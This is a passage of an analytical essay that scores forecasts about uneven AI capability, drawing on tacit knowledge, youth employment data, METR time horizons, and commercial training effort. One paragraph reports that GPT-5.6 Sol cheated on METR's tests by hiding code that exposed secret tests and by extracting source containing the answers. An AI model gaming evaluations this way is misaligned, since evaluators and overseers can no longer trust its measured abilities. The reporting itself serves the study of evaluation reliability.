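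*Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) builds this revision into its categories. It calls know-how "latent" if people can capture at least fragments of it, and keeps "tacit" in the narrow sense for the rest. It also classifies much of what earlier writers called collective tacit knowledge as latent. These categories are practical for a company deciding what to document, but a forecaster who used them could not be proved wrong, because each AI success would move a skill out of the category that is supposed to be hard for AI.

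As with verifiability, the fix is to have outsiders rate the tasks for tacitness before the results are known, then keep those ratings fixed. Schaal's three-level ratings were a start, but his top level required "extensive training, education, and seniority", so it would include a tax lawyer whose knowledge is nearly all in print.

A better criterion comes from the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch. As *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) explains it, people do some actions the same way each time, and a machine can take those over. Other actions change with the social setting, so any fixed rule goes out of date, and people have to stay in touch with the group to do them well. Their example of the second kind is writing a genuine love letter. A rater could apply this criterion by asking whether last year's instructions for a task would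 still produce good work this year.

An experiment would be better than a rating. Let $e$ be an expert's score on a task, $n$ the score of a novice, and $m$ the score of a similar novice who follows instructions the expert has written. The share of the expert's advantage that the instructions fail to pass on is

$$T = 1 - \frac{m - n}{e - n}$$

If the expert scores 90, the novice 40 and the novice with instructions 60, then $T = 1 - 20/50 = 0.6$. The novice needs unlimited time. Written instructions do not make anyone fast at mental arithmetic, so under a time limit it would look highly tacit, even though it was one of the first things computers mastered. The explanation predicts that, among tasks of similar length and with similar amounts of recorded material, AI will fall further short of experts where $T$ is high. Nobody appears to have tested this.

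### Three tasks from one job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) shows how specific a forecast about work can be. In February 2026 its author, a writer for the institute's newsletter, picked three tasks that he and his colleagues had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI system to do each one. He then forecast when a system would succeed at each task on the first attempt, counting a result as a success if he would use it in practice.

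| Task | Result, early 2026 | Odds by end of 2026 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with over forty inputs | Claude Code built a working page with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5's article had so many faults that he would sooner rewrite it from scratch | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
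| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and the institute's website | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He found writing the article easier than building the web page, but gave AI lower odds of doing it. After around forty comments, the model still wrote stilted prose with unexplained terms, and he lists its limited knowledge of his preferences as one of the causes. Those preferences are a kind of tacit knowledge learned on the job. But he also expects slow progress because writing pays less than programming and good prose is hard to measure, so his forecast draws on three explanations. The failures in Hong's later trial at the same institute are consistent with the low odds but don't settle the forecast.

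A scorer will learn little from the first deadline, December 31, 2026. If all three attempts fail, the author's average Brier score will be 0.0075, but someone who gave each task a 0% chance would score a perfect 0. If AI succeeds at just one of the tasks he gave a 10% chance, his average will rise to about 0.27. The dates with even odds are more informative. People in other jobs could make a similar table in an afternoon.

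The author chose real tasks because he distrusts benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work assignments, while the economic effects of AI stayed small. He attributes this gap to the need for benchmark tasks to be clean and self-contained. That need is a serious problem for testing the tacit-knowledge explanation, because whoever writes a benchmark question has to include what a solver needs, which is some of what a worker would have had to know. Benchmark scores will therefore tend to make tacit knowledge look less important than it is.

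### Young workers and the payroll records

Economists have looked for the effect in employment instead. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore $0.89/1.10$, or 81%, of what it would have been had it grown as fast as in the others, which is the study's 19% gap. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap.

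The same measure gave 15% with data through July 2025. The 16% in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) came from a different calculation that allowed for shocks to individual firms, so the three numbers don't form a series.

Tacit knowledge may explain why age matters. Graduates bring mostly codified knowledge, the kind taught in schools and found in books and websites, while a 45-year-old worker has had twenty years of handling real cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored every occupation on both kinds of knowledge. They used required formal education as a proxy for codified knowledge, and required work experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts as proxies for tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that scored high on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in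 occupations that scored high on tacit knowledge. When the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, only the tacit-knowledge result remains significant.

Years of experience are a rough measure of tacit knowledge. Experience also brings clients, a license and a manager's trust, and a firm that stops hiring will keep its older staff whatever they know. The researchers call these results suggestive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. For the youngest workers, controlling for education cuts the difference between the most and least exposed groups of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9.

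Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It finds that the occupations exposed to AI are mostly the ones that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both are in one model, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. The timing also supports the remote-work explanation, because junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. Temple University's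 *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting* (2026) reports similar results from the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work reduces the 18-point difference in their data only to about 15 points. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share, so they attribute the disagreement to the data sets. Lambert and Schindler's data measure hires through online résumés and end in 2025, while the payroll records run into 2026. Neither side has shown that its data are more reliable.

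Tacit knowledge plays a part in both accounts. Lambert and Schindler think remote work hurts beginners partly because they learn more slowly when they don't sit near experienced colleagues. If so, the need to learn know-how in person explains the drop in junior hiring without assuming that AI has any particular weakness, and the employment figures don't show why AI capability is uneven.

The researchers behind the payroll study decline to make predictions. Others can make forecasts and check them, because *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the new results, promises monthly updates. The gap grew by 4 points in eleven months, and if that trend continued, it would be near 23% in June 2027. A forecast based on tacit knowledge would have to add to this, for example by predicting that among equally exposed occupations, hiring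 of young people will hold up better where the tacit index is high.

### The score

| Claim | Task | Measure | Date | Threshold | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, 2026: AI has no access to the tacit dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patel, June 2025: human-like learning on the job, 50/50 by 2032 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Patel, June 2025: a small business's taxes, 50/50 by 2028 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
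| Epoch AI's author, February 2026: three office tasks, with odds and dates | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The two claims that scored 8 take much of their content from other explanations, so the unrecorded-knowledge version gets 2 and the on-the-job version gets 7. That 7 equals the score for the forecast by Kandpal and colleagues about rare facts and is higher than Wei's 5, but the result may take up to six years to arrive. The on-the-job version predicts when the weakness will end, but not how large it will be until then.

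Patel's experience with his editors suggests a quicker test. A podcast producer could give a newly hired editor and an AI system the same daily corrections for six months, letting the AI keep notes but not switching it to a newer model. Each week the producer would record the proportion of each one's suggested clips that went out unchanged. The on-the-job version implies that the AI will gain much less than the person, and a defender could commit to a gain less than a quarter as large. If the editor went from 30% to 70%, the AI would have to gain under 10 percentage points. This prediction would earn 9 points, and a trial that began in November 2026 would have a result by May 2027.

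## What the task-horizon explanation predicts

None of the explanations so far has an agreed unit of measurement. Task length is easier to measure, because anyone can time a person doing a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that AI agents struggle more with long sequences of steps than with single steps. If so, how long a task takes a person should predict whether AI can do it.

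### How METR measures a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software tasks that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

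METR hired professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. For 21 tasks it had no such times, so researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that gives its chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

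$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit gives the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's passes and fails. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at 60 minutes and $\beta$ at 0.86, for example, a model passes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

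The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how much work the task is for a person, and an AI system that succeeds is typically several times faster. One of the paper's main authors explained this in a January post for METR (2026), correcting the common reading that the AI can work alone for two hours.

The hours on METR's scale also measure how long a task takes a skilled contractor who has never seen the project. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fit the contractors' times. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. Proponents of the tacit-knowledge explanation could cite that difference as evidence for their view, since the insider's advantage is mostly familiarity with the project.

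### The trend and its first year

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" draws two forecasts from this trend. The first is that, if the results carry over to real software work, within five years AI will be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month. The paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon, which it counts as 167 working hours, is mid-2029. The second, more cautious forecast is that in under a decade AI agents will do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measurements are wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by less than two years.

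The paper also gives a faster rate, a doubling every 143 days, based on models from 2024 alone. If that trend continued, models would reach the one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in this rate because it rested on only seven models.

Enough time has passed to score the seven-month trend over a year. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, and METR (2026), in the January release of its enlarged test, Time Horizon 1.1, gives it a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on February 5, 2026. At one doubling every 207 days, the best horizon by then should have been

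$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes}$$

In its March analysis, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. The doubling time between the two models was therefore

$$\frac{346}{\log_2(719/60)} \approx 97 \text{ days}$$

The forecast correctly predicted that the horizon would grow but badly underestimated the rate, since the measured horizon was almost four times the predicted one. The faster rate, a doubling every 143 days, gives 321 minutes, still less than half the measured horizon. It makes sense to count errors in doublings because the forecast concerns a growth rate. The seven-month trend fell 1.9 doublings short and a forecast of no change fell 3.6 short, so the trend's skill against that weak baseline was 0.47. The faster rate had a skill of 0.68.

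Kwa and colleagues had been more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. They had good reason, since a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon without changing the slope. But this reasoning covers only measurement error, and progress itself could still speed up, which the paper listed as a possibility.

The 97-day doubling time is based on a 60-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, calculated before METR corrected its method, and a 719-minute horizon for Opus 4.6, calculated after. The correction, made on March 3, 2026, removed a term that had made the fitted curves too shallow. This cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Even if the correction moved the older value by 20% in either direction, the doubling time would stay between 89 and 104 days.

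The choice of tasks matters more. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and on the private ones alone Opus 4.6 reaches 7 hours 11 minutes, which gives 122 days per doubling. Most of the difference comes from a few published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". At 5 hours, the doubling time would be about 149 days, still shorter than any value in the paper's interval. For the seven-month rate to hold, Opus 4.6 would have to be near the bottom of its range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the top of its own, 106 minutes. That is unlikely, because the errors for different models tend to go in the same direction.

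Expanding the task set also changed the trend without any change in the models. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024.

Some of the acceleration in 2024 may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly as METR assumed elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, stood at about 6 minutes, so the models that followed it could reach 30 minutes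 relatively easily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, so this objection does not affect the 97-day figure.

Anyone repeating the exercise for another year should fit the line to one set of models and check it against another. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, fits the line only to models released before its chosen cutoff and compares it with later ones. It also excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours, as METR's rule requires.

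### When the tasks run out

A curve of success rate against task length can show where success drops only if the model fails some tasks. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on just 5 of them. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the estimated length at which it succeeds half the time depends heavily on the curve shape the researchers chose.

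METR's March analysis estimates the horizon of a hypothetical Opus 4.6 that never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

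Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of the times individual people take to complete a task fall within a factor of three of its true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Some tasks that look very long have been overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this reduces their 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere between zero and 60%.

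In May 2026 METR added a time horizon of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current estimates. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made horizons harder to measure in June, because METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such attempts, Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest value is at least 24 times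 the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Even at 97 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by more than a year of progress.

METR has since changed what it tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. On November 20 it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

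### A 24-hour horizon in 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence the longest 50% horizon that METR will have reported by December 31, 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but probably about 40 hours in reality.

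When she wrote, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach 15.6 hours after 351 days, close to the bottom of her range. If it doubled every 109 days, the rate METR's older tasks showed for models since 2024, it would reach 45 hours. Her median lay between these two figures, so she was predicting a moderate rate.

Cotra was working at METR a month later, when Opus 4.6 was out. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

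Whether the horizon will pass 24 hours by Cotra's deadline is less clear than her remark suggests. Claude Mythos Preview's estimate of "at least 16" hours puts it above 15, but it may or may not be above 24. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is 11.3, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. Cotra foresaw that METR would need new tasks to measure 24 hours accurately and that these would change the mix somewhat, but she did not specify how to count cheating. She also treated "too long to bound" as a sign of a horizon near 40 hours, whereas METR's tasks stopped giving reliable estimates at 16.

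A scorer can still set a scoring rule before December 31. A sensible rule would use the main estimate on METR's updated plot, count detected cheating as failure, and leave the question open if METR gives only a lower bound under 24 hours. Without such a rule, the median could miss by about half a doubling if the scorer accepts the 16-hour figure, or by about three and a half doublings if the scorer accepts the 270-hour figure.

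### Two tasks of the same length

Forecasters have used the trend to predict when AI will manage longer tasks. It is less useful for explaining uneven capability, because many of the puzzles involve tasks that take people about equally long. Within METR's software tasks, though, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes people accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

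The failures examined also fit the idea that models are weak at long sequences. In 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened in 12. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but gave up too early in 16. Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6 of the GPT-4 failures and 7 of the o1 failures.

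But task length cannot explain one of METR's findings about GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If length alone set the odds of success, most of these tasks should have shown mixed results. Something else determines which tasks GPT-5 consistently completes or fails, so a forecaster cannot predict this from length alone.

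The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is a similar hint. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work. Its chance of success then halves with every $h$ minutes of work, so $p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$, which falls to 80% at $t = 0.32h$. The 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Differences in difficulty for AI among tasks of equal length would widen the gap, although errors in timing the tasks would widen it too.

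The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI systems take 14 months, or two doublings of the horizon, to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, so a model should have reached an 80% horizon of 60 minutes by late April 2026. METR's March analysis implies that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February, so Ord's estimate of the delay was slightly too long. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was roughly ten times its 80% horizon.

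Ord also notes that the link between length and difficulty breaks down completely for some tasks. AI fails at simple spatial reasoning that takes a person seconds, yet quickly does other jobs that would take a person extremely long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus centers his criticism on this point in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praises the care that went into METR's tasks, one of which, a payment-processing program, took people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But he considers human time a flawed measure of what is hard for a machine, and mocks predictions about hour-long tasks when models have trouble circling the letter r in "strawberry".

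METR says that AI capabilities are jagged and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. Even among its software tasks of the same length, models do worse on "messier" ones, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources. On the new judgment tasks, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

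The Russian technology site iXBT reports internal OpenAI figures that allow a rough comparison between task length and kind of work (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

| Research work at OpenAI | Share that AI agents completed |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March |
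| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points, while changing the kind of work lowers it by up to 54. The kinds of work probably differ in length too, so length may explain part of the larger drop. OpenAI also warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

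Applying METR's formula to the first two rows gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for this work, and about 50 minutes in March, though the March value lies well below the range of the data. On METR's own tasks, the 50% horizon was 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from similar data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

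Proponents can answer that every kind of work has its own horizon. That saves the explanation, but the differences between horizons are then the unevenness itself, and task length no longer explains why one horizon is two hours and another sixteen. The answer would be worth having if all horizons grew at a common rate. If they all doubled every 97 days, a field whose horizon was a sixteenth of another's would be four doublings, or 13 months, behind it. A forecaster could then measure a field's horizon once and predict when it would reach a given length. Kwa and colleagues did find similar growth on messier and cleaner tasks, but only within their own set. Naam's widening gap, if it holds up, is evidence against a common rate.

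*How to game the METR plot* argues that a time horizon may add little information to plain accuracy. It also notes that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that mattered most in 2025, one to four hours, and that their topics were public. A company that trained on those topics for commercial reasons could lengthen its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

An experiment could test the explanation more directly than any trend. If a model completes 10% of a set of eight-hour jobs and its errors fall evenly over time, its chance of getting through any single hour is $0.1^{1/8}$, or 75%. Researchers could cut each job into one-hour pieces, give the model the correct result of the previous hour each time, and run every piece eight times. About 87% of the pieces should then show between four and seven passes. If the model instead lacks particular skills, most pieces will pass every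 time and a few will never pass. A defender of the explanation could predict in advance that at least two-thirds of the pieces will have mixed results. That prediction looks risky, because only a third of GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours were mixed.

### The score

| Claim | Task | Measure | Date | Threshold | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025: agents struggle with long sequences more than they lack single skills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
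| Kwa and colleagues, 2025: the 50% horizon on software tasks doubles about every seven months | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025: AI can automate many month-long software tasks within five years | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cotra, January 2026: a longest METR horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The claims about METR's test lose a point on the task criterion because most of the test is private. Cotra's claim keeps full marks on the measure criterion because the cheating problem became known after she wrote it.

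The seven-month trend matches the best totals so far and has the advantage over Patel's bets that a new model tests it every few months, which is why its rate looked wrong within a year. But the explanation does not imply the trend. The belief that AI fails at long tasks because small errors accumulate gives no reason to expect a doubling in seven months rather than three or twelve, and the faster growth of 2025 gave no reason to abandon that belief. The explanation does imply the prediction in the first row, that long sequences are the weak point, and that prediction scores 2.

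## What the commercial-effort explanation predicts

If an AI agent's horizon is two hours for one kind of work and sixteen hours for another, company budgets may be part of the reason. According to the commercial-effort explanation, AI systems are good at what companies have paid to make them good at. Companies pay for experts to write practice tasks, simulated workplaces where a model can attempt them, and computing time for the attempts. Karpathy added the same idea to his account in 2026 with the phrase "labs care."

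### Which tasks people compare

AI researchers have turned Moravec's 1988 remark about perception and reasoning into a general rule that tasks hard for people are easy for AI, and tasks easy for people are hard for AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that nobody has tested this rule. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. The table shows the four combinations of easy and hard for people and AI, with his examples.

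| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring an image's brightness, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices |

Programmers quietly solve tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and serious researchers mostly avoid problems on which nobody makes progress. That leaves tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and web search, which is the reverse. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Across all 100, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is zero. Among the 50 that researchers talk about, it is −1, only because the other 50 are left out. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on, and that it can't predict which problems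 will be easy for AI.

Narayanan's best example is computer vision, which people used to cite as proof of Moravec's paradox until deep learning made it work around 2012. Most of the science behind deep learning was already known when Moravec wrote his book, but researchers had not yet thought of running it on graphics chips. Narayanan recommends that policymakers stop relying on predictions and prepare for technologies that are clearly coming. Waymo, for example, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and people are only now arguing about the drivers who will lose work.

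Narayanan's argument removes the evidence for one rule, but it doesn't show that every other rule must fail or that effort produces skill. AI researchers are very interested in soccer, and AI is still bad at it. When Narayanan speculates about what limits AI reasoning, he suggests that nobody can give a model fast, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments, and that medical reasoning is limited by current medical knowledge. Those are the verifiability and data-abundance explanations. To make forecasts from commercial effort, its proponents need a case where a company chose to pursue a skill before AI acquired it.

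### The chess case

Karpathy's example is the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he attributes to a huge amount of added chess data. In the talk transcribed as *Andrej Karpathy*, he said this was public information that he "saw on the internet".

An appendix to OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's training text included chess games written as lists of moves, and only games whose players had Elo ratings of 1800 or higher. Someone therefore chose games by good players for GPT-4. But the appendix doesn't give the number of games or mention GPT-3.5, so it can't show that the data was new. It also reports that larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles without any extra training on puzzles. Since those models had all trained on chess games, size must have contributed too.

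Measured playing strength makes this explanation harder to believe. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released a model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One programmer had it play 150 games against the chess program Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and estimated its rating at about 1800. Despite its older version number, it was much better than GPT-4. At least one observer attributed this result to effort too, guessing that OpenAI had trained for chess after somebody added a chess test to its public collection.

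The way people asked for a move affected how well the models played chess. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who had found most language models terrible at chess except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model continues a text, while the others use a chat format. GPT-4o played almost as well when Dynomight gave it three examples and had it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. Some of the apparent difference between generations of models may therefore come from the format of the question.

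Karpathy's claim that GPT-4 trained on selected chess games is documented, but the quantity, the comparison with GPT-3.5 and the size of the effect are anecdotal. A comparison between companies gives better support. Willison observed in late 2024 that no other developer's model had shown a talent for chess, and he thinks OpenAI's chess games explain the difference. His inference is reasonable, although other developers had not disclosed whether their training text included chess.

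### Effort inferred from the result

In both chess stories, someone infers from a model's good play that its developer must have worked on chess. People reason the same way about failures. In the edited transcript that Karpathy posted, he complains that AI-written code is often bloated and that models could not simplify a small program of his, however often he asked. He thinks this is probably because training has no reward for elegant code, or because the reward "is not good enough".

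Karpathy may be right, but he infers what happened in training from the bad code. His second possibility would also cover a company that spent a fortune on elegant code and failed. A proponent who reasons like this can explain any score by saying that the companies cared about the tasks AI does well and didn't care enough about the ones it does badly. The same proponent could explain the jump on ARC-AGI-3 by saying that the companies started caring once the test became famous.

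A forecaster can fix this by recording the evidence of effort, with dates, before looking at the results. The record would list which tasks each company is reported to be paying for, how long that spending should take to affect a released model, and which tasks to use for comparison. Companies keep most of this information secret, but three kinds of evidence do become public: purchases of training environments, hiring of specialists to write tasks, and the benchmarks companies quote when they launch a model.

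A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act and get a score. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* reports that AI developers were paying startups for copies of popular programs such as Salesforce and Excel, and that one of these startups, Fleet, had reached a valuation of $750 million. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* reports that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

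The several reports of that figure have one origin, since Shafaq News credits it to TechCrunch, which credits it to The Information. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, calls it a rumor and says "up to" instead of "more than". It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Plans can change, and the total spending doesn't show which skills a company is buying. For example, a copy of Excel could help a model with the work of an accountant, a purchasing agent or a school secretary.

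### Former bankers and the GDPval test

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers’ Workload* (October 2025) describes a secret OpenAI project called Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers wrote prompts and built financial models for $150 an hour. A financial model is a spreadsheet that projects a company's accounts, for instance to value it before it sells shares to the public. The Decoder's *Bloomberg*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that outside vendors recruited the bankers and that each built one model a week.

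That comes to more than 5,000 financial models a year. If each took ten hours, which is only a guess to show the scale, OpenAI would pay 100 people a total of about $7.8 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion it reportedly planned to spend in 2025. A forecaster who relies on such reports therefore sees a small part of the effort.

OpenAI's GDPval test can be used to look for an effect. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with 1,320 tasks, 30 for each, 220 of which are public, 5 for each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a human expert's without being told which was which. The occupations include financial and investment analysts, whose work is close to what the Mercury bankers did, and recreation workers, concierges and private detectives,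 whom none of these spending reports mention.

In 2025, before the Mercury report, every model usually lost to the human expert in some occupations, while several models came near parity in others. The best models did especially well in government, retail and wholesale trade. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists the same three sectors as the strongest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which led the test overall.

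The published 2026 results combine all 44 occupations. GPT-5 had beaten or tied the expert in 38.8% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9%, according to Aigazine, an AI news site. LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 at its launch in April 2026, six months after the Mercury report. These figures don't show whether scores rose more on the financial analysts' tasks than on the others, so we can't tell from them whether the bankers made a difference.

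They do limit how much targeted spending can explain. Each occupation contributes the same number of tasks. Suppose that projects like Mercury covered four occupations, and that GPT-5 lost every comparison in those four while GPT-5.5 won every one. Even then, the average for the 40 occupations without such a project would have risen by more than 40 points, from 42.7% to 83.4%.

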